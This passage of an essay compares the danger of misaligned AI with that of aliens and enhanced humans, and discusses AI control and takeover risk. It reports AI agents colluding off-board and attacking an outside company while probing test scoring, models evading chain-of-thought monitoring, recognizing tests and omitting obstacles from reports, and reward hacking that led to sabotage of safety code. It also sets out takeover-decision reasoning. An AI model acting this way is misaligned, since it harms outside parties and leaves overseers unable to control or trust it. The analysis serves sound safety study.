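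Grace also does not expect someone twice as smart as everyone else to have technology twice as good. They could buy more of the existing technology, but one person adds almost nothing to it. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and it still took years after the mathematician John von Neumann joined. A machine somewhat smarter than a person might save a lot of effort on one research project, but it could not replace a society of researchers.

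However, Grace doesn't think this necessarily makes AI much less dangerous. AI systems can learn much of what humanity knows by reading the internet. Her best guess is that they will easily outdo people at using this knowledge and at coordinating with one another, which would put them in an even stronger position than their individual intelligence suggests. A developer with enough chips could also run a hundred thousand copies of a system, which partly answers her point about the Manhattan Project.

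But the ability to copy itself does not give an AI a place in society. People's power depends on whether others employ, pay, listen to or obey them, and humans could refuse to do any of this for AI. This limits a misaligned AI, though the limit weakens as companies give AI more work and computer access. It would also constrain an AI less if that AI could persuade people to act for it or manage without them.

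### How people control AI

Developers can control AI in ways that nobody can control a foreign state or a dictator. They decide what an AI learns from and which behaviour its training rewards. They can put a copy in a staged situation, erase its memory, change one detail and run the test again thousands of times. Many systems write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AI systems can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Researchers can also look inside the neural network for patterns of activity that represent particular concepts. Developers choose which tools and computer networks an AI can access, and they can switch it off, go back to an earlier version or retrain it.

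These methods have limits. People cannot switch off a copy of the AI that they cannot find. Tests are less informative if the AI recognizes them and behaves better than it would elsewhere, and reading the AI's reasoning only helps if the reasoning shows what the AI intends to do.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The test should have kept them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized. About 700 joined the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably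 responsible, and then moved to contain them.

METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked. They do not appear to have sought power over anyone. Yet this narrow goal was enough to lead systems far from superintelligent to start a coordinated attack on an outside company. OpenAI was still able to act against them, but only a week after the attack had ended. An agent trying to escape human control might have used that week to make itself much harder to stop.

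OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, which checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The AI Security Institute found the opposite pattern in a simulation, where a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute ran Astra without OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, so its figure does not apply to the product that customers use. Even so, the two results show that a perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

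GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in OpenAI's internal tests, and the company shelved the release it had planned for October 2026. Reuters reported this in September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Control worked better than it had in July, but only because the tests revealed the problem before release and the company was willing to give up a product.

In November, OpenAI said that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from the model's system card, the safety document published with it. He thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see a model's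 actions as well as its reasoning, but he expects reading the reasoning to lose most of its value soon. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring, and the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though those scores are less reassuring if the model is also better at recognizing tests.

Rodriguez points out that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, people have less time to check that each one is safe before it starts work on its successor. Humans have the most control over weak systems running on their developers' own computers, and could lose all control over a superintelligence that had copied itself elsewhere.

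### How close AI values are to human values

Language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Carlsmith, in the essay that compares AI motivations with image classifiers, argues that this order matters because a model already understands what people mean by honesty when developers begin to reward honest behaviour. Honesty itself may therefore become part of what motivates the model. Natural selection, by contrast, could not directly give humans the goal of spreading their genes, because humans had no concept of genes until recently.

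Carlsmith also takes comfort from how well fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to somewhat unfamiliar situations. In Carlsmith's view, people who count every strange outburst by a chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many times that nothing went wrong. Grace suggests that if people learn their values largely from examples, an AI that learns from human examples might differ from people by about as much as they differ from one another, and more data could bring it even closer.

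An AI can understand human values without sharing them, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Training rewards behavior, so an AI that behaves well only to get through training can earn the same reward as one that behaves well because it shares human values. Grace acknowledges that the values of an AI that is only trying to get through training could be almost anything. Carlsmith expects that the motivations of current systems would look quite strange if we understood them properly, and he finds some of their published reasoning creepy. He also notes that researchers who look inside networks may find mostly human-like concepts because those are the easiest to recognize.

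*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences in the first place. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models to choose between two of them. They then looked for an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome that would predict the choices:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) - μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

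Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability, so the chance is 50% when the two outcomes have the same average utility and approaches 100% as x's average utility rises further above the other's. The formula cannot fit a model that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula fit more capable models better, and such circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest models.

An AI's preferences can be consistent and still be bad. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and more capable models were more opposed to changes in their values. An AI's preferences could also be perfectly consistent but have zero correlation with human values, and their consistency would then only make the AI better at pursuing the wrong things.

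The method's forced choices, however, make a model pick one option even if it has no preference, and the model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what it would do as an agent. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural preferences models express vary greatly with how the questions are presented. The exchange rate between lives may therefore reflect the questionnaire more than any goal GPT-4o would pursue.

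*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) examined how a small amount of bad training affects a model's behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment apparently came from training on examples of an assistant willing to harm its users, rather than from the insecure code itself.

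The same effect later appeared with other kinds of training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that an internal pattern they associated with a toxic character strongly influenced the behaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to realign the model.

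*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary training than these experiments, which used data the researchers had chosen to be harmful. Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, though the model still cheated.

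The experiments support both sides. The misaligned models often behaved like villains in human stories, which suggests that they use human concepts. But a villain's values may be negatively correlated with ours, which is worse than indifference. If a few thousand examples can turn a helpful assistant into a villain, no single correlation describes the model's values. The outcome of a takeover would depend on the values of the character that took over, and a villain is more likely to take over than a helpful assistant. Retraining can reverse the change fairly easily, but only while people still control the model.

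Carlsmith observes that AI systems have so far misbehaved mostly while pursuing goals that people can recognize, such as completing a task. The Hugging Face attack fits this description if METR is right about the agents' interest in the scoring. The attack is evidence against current systems having bizarre secret goals, but it shows that an AI can cause serious harm without such goals.

### Whether a safe AI has to share human values

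Carlsmith thinks much of the debate about strange AI values sets the wrong standard. He accepts that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, the result would be roughly worthless to us. He would therefore avoid building AI with long-term goals of its own. He wants AI that follows instructions safely and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. A person can refuse to steal without calculating the consequences, and an AI might refuse to seize power in a similar way. Its reasons could be quite unlike a human's, as long as it refused whenever it actually had the opportunity.

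In Carlsmith's account, an AI's decision depends on how satisfied it is with the best peaceful option, how much it wants the power on offer, how much it fears failure and how averse it is to the act itself. He calls the last of these inhibition. The earlier condition for when an attempt pays can include it as an extra cost i:

p - c - i > w

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and peaceful work at 0.2. A takeover attempt has a 90% chance of success, and making the attempt subtracts 0.05. Without any inhibition, the AI would try, because the attempt is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, which is more than 0.2. An inhibition of 0.7 lowers that value to 0.15, so the AI would not try. The inhibition makes the AI safer without changing the future it prefers.

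A capable AI can search for a route to power that its inhibitions do not cover. Suppose there are 20 routes to power, and training has a 95% chance of creating a strong enough inhibition against each one. If these chances are independent, training has only a 36% chance of covering all 20. A more capable AI will find more routes. Training can do better if it creates a general aversion to taking power, because the chances are then no longer independent. But people would still have to know that this aversion extends to situations they have never tested.

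Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and he agrees that strange motivations make it worse because people cannot easily predict how they will apply in a new situation. His argument also offers no special protection against an AI that fakes good behaviour during training. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate capability, which could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. (He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, though he was speaking only for himself.)

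If Carlsmith is right, value correlation is a poor measure of how likely an AI is to take over. An AI with a correlation of zero is harmless if it reliably refuses to seize power and stays under human control. An AI with perfect long-term values might still seize power, because the usual reasons for seeking it would, in Carlsmith's view, apply with about the same force. People would then lose control to the AI, even though it would use its power well.

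How closely an AI's values match human values matters much more once the AI has taken over, because its inhibitions have failed or never existed, and people can no longer correct it.

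## Aliens, at human level and far beyond it

Barnett's alien immigrants would arrive as roughly our equals, so humans might be able to resist them, govern them or live beside them. If a far more advanced alien civilization already controlled our part of the universe, humans could do none of these things, and what happened to humans would depend on what the aliens wanted.

### Human-level aliens on Earth

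Shah argues that the immigrants would be worse than human-level misaligned AI, mostly because humans would have less control over them. His argument about control is strong, since humans could neither retrain the aliens nor switch them off. Even testing them would be hard, because an alien would remember the first interview and could warn the others. Barnett also stipulates that the aliens are conscious, so killing or imprisoning them as a precaution would be a serious wrong, and decent people would hesitate to use even what control they had.

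Humans would also not know how many aliens were coming. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 will come through the portal and a 1% chance that a billion will. The expected number is about 10 million, almost entirely because of the 1% case. Ten thousand aliens with weapons no better than ours could hardly conquer the Earth by themselves, but a billion might. People would have to decide how to treat the first arrivals before knowing how many would come.

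Humans might be able to close the portal, which would limit the number of arrivals but do nothing about the aliens already here. If the aliens built it, they have technology that we lack, so their armies would be above human level even though their minds are not.

AI can multiply and spread in ways that the aliens cannot. A million aliens whose population doubled every 25 years would take a century to reach 16 million, while a million copies of an AI could become 16 million as soon as someone, or the AI itself, found enough chips. The aliens also need food and shelter, and they can't send themselves across the internet or hide on a server.

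Human-level AI may not stay at human level for long, because AI capabilities have been growing fast. The aliens' abilities would presumably change about as slowly as ours, unless they enhanced themselves or built their own AI. Humans might therefore start with much more control over the AI than over the aliens but lose it within a few years, while their position against the aliens stayed about the same.

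Values are harder to compare. Unlike current AI systems, the aliens would not have learned from human writing. They would probably care about safety, resources and their own young, which would give them and humans things to trade but also things to fight over. An AI would not need farmland for food, though it might want the land for power stations.

Shah's ranking seems right if the AI is still on its developers' computers and the aliens are numerous. A few thousand aliens would probably be less dangerous than a misaligned AI that had escaped and could copy itself freely, even if each copy were no cleverer than a person.

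### Small forces that conquered empires

Equal intelligence has not always protected people from conquest by strangers. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early 1500s in which a small European force defeated much larger powers. Kokotajlo was arguing against the common view that an AI would need something like godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, because it would start in a laboratory with almost no money or other resources. He describes this view in a talk on the same cases, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

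Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on the way and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him in the capital, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him for a time. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the governor sent a Spanish force twice the size of his to arrest him, so he had to march back to the coast to defeat it. The people of Tenochtitlán drove the Spaniards out in 1520, with heavy losses. Cortés returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too.

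Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was suffering from a plague, and one of two rival brothers had just won a civil war. Pizarro approached the new emperor with a promise of peace, ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him hostage. He gave orders through the emperor for months, then murdered him and allied with Inca generals to take the capital. A puppet ruler later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the city. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves and did not gain complete control until 1572.

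The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, helped plan a Portuguese campaign to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its strategic ports. He had largely succeeded by 1513, usually fighting with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world despite few resources, little knowledge of the place and internal feuds, with only a modest lead in technology and cunning. He doubts that technology alone was enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo thinks they would not have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had experience with similar conquests. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the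 Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a century. The Europeans' opponents had no such experience and often misjudged them.

He does not claim to be a historian, and other readers, including Barnett, thought he had neglected disease. By some estimates, diseases from Europe and Africa eventually killed 90 to 95% of the native population of the Americas. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed an emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Barnett attributed this to African immunity to the diseases that had devastated the Americas.

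Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had made the empires 90% weaker, they would still have been far stronger than the invaders. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses too. They disagree partly about how much a society's power depends on coordination. Barnett's view on that seems more plausible, but the timing also matters, because many of the deaths came after the decisive battles. Kokotajlo first cautioned that his conclusion might hold only in "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

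Afonso's campaign is the best reply to the objection, since neither plague nor civil war helped him. But it is also the least impressive of the three conquests. He took ports rather than whole empires, had more support from home than the others, and probably benefited a good deal from better ships.

The local allies raise a different problem, because Spaniards made up only about 1% of their own side in the final attack on Tenochtitlán. This was more a war between native peoples in which the Spaniards came out on top than a victory of 1,000 people over an empire. Macmillan's textbook page *Making Historical Arguments* also says Spain's military advantages are not enough to explain the result. One of those advantages was that the Spaniards fought to destroy the enemy's ability to resist, while the Mexicans fought to extract tribute and take captives, whom they sometimes paused in battle to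 sacrifice.

The role of allies makes the cases more relevant to AI, if anything. Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover might look like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge. Aliens who had just arrived and did not speak our languages would have a harder time finding human allies than an AI that already works for millions of people. But the aliens might have experience from conquering other worlds, which no AI has, and Kokotajlo thinks such experience was important to the Europeans. He supposes that greater intelligence might substitute for experience, but his cases cannot test this because everyone in them was human.

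We cannot estimate from three successes how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo says that he did not cherry-pick them, because he predicted that a third case would exist before he found Afonso, and because the conquistadors did not have a long record of failures. But all three come from one small region in a short period, when people on opposite sides of the world had only just met. Governments today know this history and can warn one another within minutes. The conquests do show that an attacker need not begin with more resources than its victims. This makes both human-level aliens and human-level AI look more dangerous, but the conquests are little evidence of which is worse.

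### Whether aliens would make good successors

Humans would have no hope of resisting a far more advanced alien civilization, so its probability of success would be close to 1. The remaining question is what share of value would be lost.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 when people should be happy to leave the universe to an AI that does not share their goals. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90% as much as the future with aligned AI.

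Christiano's case for valuing an alien future starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people in poverty even if they can never repay him, largely because he would want their help if the situation were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens, and would hesitate to let the people of Earth benefit by harming the people of Alpha Centauri. He would find this argument extremely compelling for an agent that came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as we did. He also doubts that moral value depends on small details of a civilization's history, such as whether its planet was 10% smaller than ours.

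An AI does not come from that range. Christiano thinks that people who welcome whatever AI chooses to do are comparing it to their children, and that comparing it to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximizing profit, or some strange goal that grew out of profit. He accepts that neither comparison is close. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that pessimism about AI also rests on a crude picture, that of a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

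Christiano also separates whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it wants good things. A conscious AI could deserve kindness and still do nothing worthwhile with the universe. He worries that developers will be able to make AI systems that are very good at attracting sympathy, so people may wrongly hand them power out of sympathy. The same distinction applies to aliens. Barnett's immigrants deserve decent treatment because they are conscious, but they might still rule badly.

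Christiano proposed a strange way of building an unaligned AI to show that at least some unaligned AI would be a good successor. Humans would simulate a planet like Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produced a civilization slightly less mature than ours. Humans would then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Because its members would be software, they might think a thousand times faster than we do and could soon overtake us. They would be both aliens and AI, with goals that nobody had designed.

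If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive another's. Christiano thinks this swap would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilizations would accept new worlds without giving up their own, so he would test each simulated civilization and release it only if its members would make the same offer to others. If just one in ten passed, he would have to simulate about ten to find a suitable one.

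He also gives a self-interested reason for making the offer. Humanity can't be sure it isn't in such a simulation itself, with someone outside checking whether it is generous. If humanity is in one, being generous could get it out.

The test may be the weakest part of the plan. A civilization can fully simulate only one that needs less computing power than it does, so if each had to simulate the next in full, control could only pass to smaller and smaller civilizations. The testers would instead have to use partial simulations to predict what unfamiliar beings would do, which one critic thought might be about as hard as aligning AI. Christiano was more hopeful, because the testers could rerun events under many conditions and ask some of the aliens for help. But the aliens might realize they were being tested and pretend to be generous, much as a misaligned AI might.

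Christiano calls the scheme completely insane and a hopelessly difficult way to build AI. He offers it as an argument that good successors exist. He still strongly prefers aligned AI, because it would give humans more time to think before making an irreversible choice. If forced to guess, he would say that the value of an unaligned AI's own flourishing could make up for about 25% of the expected value lost by building it, though further thought might lower that figure to 0 or raise it above 90%.

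### Putting odds on alien and AI futures

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, made the comparison between aliens and misaligned AI directly in 2022. He imagined that a random alien species, which had solved its own alignment problem, arrived tomorrow and used superintelligence to shape our part of the universe as it liked. He then gave rough odds for seven outcomes, and did the same for a misaligned superintelligence built by humans. For the aliens, the odds from best to worst are 1:1:40:20:25:5:~0. For misaligned AI, they are 1:9 between a conscious and an unconscious future of little value. As percentages, they come to:

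| Outcome | What it means | Aliens | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 1% | ~0 |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as thriving human civilizations everywhere, with far less pointless misfortune | 1% | ~0 |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 43% | ~0 |
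| Conscious "meh" | Worse than pretty good, no worse than an empty region, and full of conscious experience | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 27% | 90% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty region | 5% | ~0 |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | ~0 |

Here ~0 means less than 0.5%, and the alien column adds up to 99% because of rounding. The aliens have about a 46% chance of producing a future that is at least pretty good, while the misaligned AI has almost none. Soares describes the numbers as off-the-cuff and unstable, and they aren't based on a model, so his reasons deserve more attention than the exact figures.

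Soares's main reason is that evolution probably shaped the aliens' values somewhat as it shaped ours. Evolution favours creatures that survive and reproduce among other creatures, while AI training favours systems that do well at tasks their developers have chosen. He thinks human kindness spread beyond the family because people's success depended on others besides their close relatives, they were not clever enough to calculate the exact benefit of every kind act, and events moved too fast for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again. Some aliens may have had a similar history. He doubts that developers could get the same result by rewarding AI systems for multiplying, because AI differs too much from living things and the artificial environment would differ too much from nature.

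Soares does not expect aliens to be especially friendly. He tentatively guesses that many would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller number would be kind. Aliens who care about some of the same things as humans could also do more harm than an indifferent machine. A species that understands suffering and enjoys causing it could make the universe worse than an empty one, so he gives the aliens a 5% chance of a weak dystopia and the AI almost none. By his figures, someone who cared only about avoiding futures worse than nothing would prefer the misaligned AI.

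That preference depends on his near-zero figure, which may be too low. An indifferent superintelligence might build vast numbers of worker agents, and it would have no reason to spare them pain if pain were an efficient way to guide their behaviour. Soares would answer that AI systems are very unlikely to be conscious. He thinks human consciousness was an accident of our evolution. If people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AI systems, he thinks there is about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

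The same view of consciousness makes the aliens' score harder to interpret. Soares gives odds of only 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced alien species are conscious, though he allows about a one-in-four chance that his theory contains a huge mistake. Yet he expects only 27% of alien futures to be both mediocre and unconscious, so he must be counting some civilizations without conscious experience as pretty good. He suggests that people might come to value a species with a rich history and culture even if it felt nothing. A reader who thinks only conscious beings matter would need to move much of the 43% into a lower row, which would shrink the aliens' lead over AI.

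The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AI because Soares considers only aliens who aligned their own AI. He guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI instead, so a random species with superintelligence is a worse prospect than the table suggests.

The biggest difficulty for Soares's argument is that current AI systems learn from human writing. Aliens may have evolved as humans did, but they would not have learned from our writing. An AI trained on it receives a great deal of information about what people value, even though the AI came about through a very different process. Soares compares the processes that produce values and gives little weight to the possibility that an AI could learn values directly. On the evidence about language models so far, the 10% and 90% for misaligned AI look too confident. The models have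 absorbed human concepts, and those that turned malicious after bad training often behaved like villains from human stories. Both findings suggest more overlap with human values than Soares allowed, and so a higher chance of a pretty good future and also of a terrible one.

Overlap in concepts is still weaker than overlap in goals, and later training for success at long tasks could push an AI's goals further from anything in the text. To match the aliens, a misaligned AI that had taken over would need about a 46% chance of producing at least a pretty good future. The present evidence doesn't support a number that high, particularly since an AI that seizes power is unlikely to be typical of AI systems. But we have much less evidence about aliens. We have never observed one, and Soares can generalize from only one technological species, humans. A modest advantage for the aliens seems reasonable,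 but accepting a gap as wide as the one in the table requires trusting a theory of alien minds.

### How likely contact is

Soares argues that aliens probably exist but are very far away. If intelligent life rarely evolves, humans should have appeared at a roughly random point in the period when the universe can support complex life. If it evolves easily, some civilizations will expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and take the resources in their path. New intelligent species could then evolve only early, before those civilizations reached their planets. Humans do seem to be early. Soares roughly estimates that they appeared within about a billion years of when intelligent life first became possible. He credits many of these ideas to the economist Robin Hanson, who, with co-authors, calls such civilizations "grabby" aliens.

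The same reasoning gives a rough distance to other alien civilizations. If many expansionist ones had arisen nearby long before us, they would already have taken Earth. Intelligent life might have evolved here about 100 million years sooner if dinosaurs had not dominated the planet for so long, so Soares thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away. Contact would then come hundreds of millions or billions of years from now. The argument is far from conclusive, since humans might be early by luck, and nobody knows exactly when complex life became possible. Soares calls it weak to moderate evidence.

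Aliens would be a tiny danger in the near future if contact were certain within the next billion years and equally likely in any year. Under this invented assumption, the chance of contact within the next century is one in 10 million. Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 is 500,000 times higher. Even if the aliens' values were much worse than an AI's, aliens would contribute far less to expected loss this century.

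In the very long run, the danger from aliens depends on whether humanity has developed aligned superintelligence. Soares gives odds of 4:1 that aliens or alien-built AI would eventually overpower a humanity that never developed superintelligence. If humanity had aligned superintelligence, he expects that both sides would have reached the limits of technology by the time they met, and neither would have an easy way to destroy the other. They would then do better by trading than by fighting, even if the aliens would gladly have killed us when we were weak.

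Distant aliens also complicate Barnett's contrast between an asteroid and misaligned AI. If other civilizations are expanding, they might settle the region around an empty Earth. Soares thinks that if the nearest aliens are 500 million light-years away, human extinction would waste the energy of the stars within that distance. In 2025, Maxime Riché examined the assumption behind this by asking whether other civilizations would use the same resources comparably well. If they would, human extinction would be a much smaller loss than it seems. A misaligned AI that spread outward and kept them away would cause a greater loss than the asteroid, unless its own civilization were about as good as theirs.

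Soares guesses that if humanity had no superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually take over and a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens does. If their chances of taking an abandoned region were in the same 5:3 ratio, the region would have about a 29% chance of a future that was at least pretty good, compared with almost none under our own misaligned AI. The asteroid would then be the smaller loss for the universe as a whole, although it would kill everyone on Earth, and the next inhabitants might take hundreds of millions of years to arrive.

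## Genetically enhanced and uploaded humans

Unlike aliens, genetically enhanced and uploaded humans would start out sharing human history and culture, so they are a good test of whether human values are enough to make more capable agents safe.

### Choosing among embryos

The most practical form of genetic enhancement is embryo selection. In IVF, a clinic usually fertilizes several eggs. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and add up the small effects of many genetic variants. The total is a "polygenic score", which predicts a trait such as height, disease risk, or performance on intelligence tests. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score.

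The expected gain follows the same rule as for an agent choosing among outcomes:

expected gain = r × s × expected maximum of N draws from the bell curve

Here N is the number of embryos, s is the standard deviation of the genetic differences between them, and r is the correlation between the score and those differences. Suppose s is 7.5 IQ points, half the standard deviation in the whole population. The table compares a perfect score with a fairly weak one (both values of r are illustrative).

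| Number of embryos | Gain in IQ points if r = 1 | Gain in IQ points if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 7.3 |

The gain from embryo selection rises slowly with the number of embryos because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Few couples get even ten usable embryos from one round of IVF.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, with larger effects building up over several generations. They thought eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could allow much greater changes. A couple might then choose among hundreds of embryos. Scientists might also grow new eggs and sperm from the best embryos and select again, fitting several generations of selection into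 a few years.

Later research suggests that gains would be well below those from a perfect score, though most of it concerns disease rather than intelligence. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, modelled how much parents could reduce their children's risk of disease, and found that the reduction depends on how they choose embryos. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, interpreted the analysis as predicting few benefits from selecting against traits that depend on many genes. In 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared choosing embryos by a breast cancer score with choosing them by the usual visual grading. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking.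 According to the same study, polygenic scores also work less well among relatives than in the general population, which is a serious weakness when the embryos are all siblings.

The scores also predict poorly for people unlike those in the original genetic studies, according to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*. *Foretelling the Future* notes that most data on embryo screening still comes from models rather than from children.

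### Why enhanced children would be a small danger

A child conceived this way at the end of 2026 would turn 18 in 2045. By then, AI companies would have had time to train many generations of models, and governments would have had almost two decades to see how the first enhanced children were turning out.

Genetically enhanced people would also be few at first. Suppose clinics produced 10,000 enhanced children a year with an average IQ of 110 instead of 100. About 98 of them would score above 145, or 85 more than without selection. If the rest of the world's children followed the usual bell curve, about 175,000 of those born in the same year would also score that high. If every couple on Earth used embryo selection, the number of children scoring above 145 would rise about sevenfold, which could change the world a great deal. But almost everyone in that generation would then be enhanced, so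 they would have few unenhanced peers to dominate.

Genetically enhanced humans would get their values from the same sources as other people. Embryo selection only chooses among children a couple could have had anyway, so a child from one round of selection would be no stranger than an unusually bright sibling. Enhanced children would learn to speak from ordinary parents and spend years depending on them. As adults, they would still have one body each and would need other people's cooperation to get much done.

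Repeated selection in a laboratory would weaken this protection, because it could produce people unlike anyone who has ever lived. Selecting hard for intelligence might change temperament by accident, and a government could deliberately select for obedience. Even so, each group would take about 20 years to grow up, so people could notice that something had gone wrong and stop.

### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

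Enhanced humans could also affect the danger from AI even if they never take over. If they are good at science, many may work for AI companies and speed up the development of dangerous systems. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, considers this worry valid in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), but expects the benefits to be larger.

He begins with a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, he says, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. He admits that this is not a proof. The first step also comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Someone who thinks that clever researchers are speeding humanity towards disaster could reply that a slightly less intelligent species would be safer, at least for a while.

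Benson-Tilsen's argument about ideas is better. Good outcomes generally require more understanding than bad ones, just as surgery requires more knowledge than cutting someone open, so extra intelligence should help more with the good ones. The difference is larger with AI, because people trying to build a powerful AI can learn from many failures, while people trying to make a superintelligence safe may get only one attempt. They would have to work out the answer in advance, and he thinks nobody yet has the ideas to do so.

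He also expects more able people to create abundance, which would weaken the case for gambling on AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer, fewer people would feel they needed a machine to do it. Smarter AI researchers might see the danger sooner, and people would find it harder to dismiss warnings from many others who were obviously more competent than they were. He grants that very intelligent people can deceive themselves when their work depends on it, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them.

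The effect of enhancement on AI risk also depends on who has access to it. If enhancement were widely available, the majority who do not want dangerous AI would become better at restraining the minority who build it. If only a few people had enhancement, the people building dangerous AI might get it first and escape regulation.

The effect of enhancement depends largely on which careers enhanced people choose. Suppose they chose careers in the same proportions as today's researchers, so that work on AI capabilities and work on safety both went twice as fast. This would help if safety research mainly lacks ideas, but hurt if safety researchers mainly need time to observe each new system, since they would have half as long. Benson-Tilsen replies that if society sends its cleverest people into dangerous work, fixing this is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true,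 but enhanced people could do harm in that work before anyone fixes the problem.

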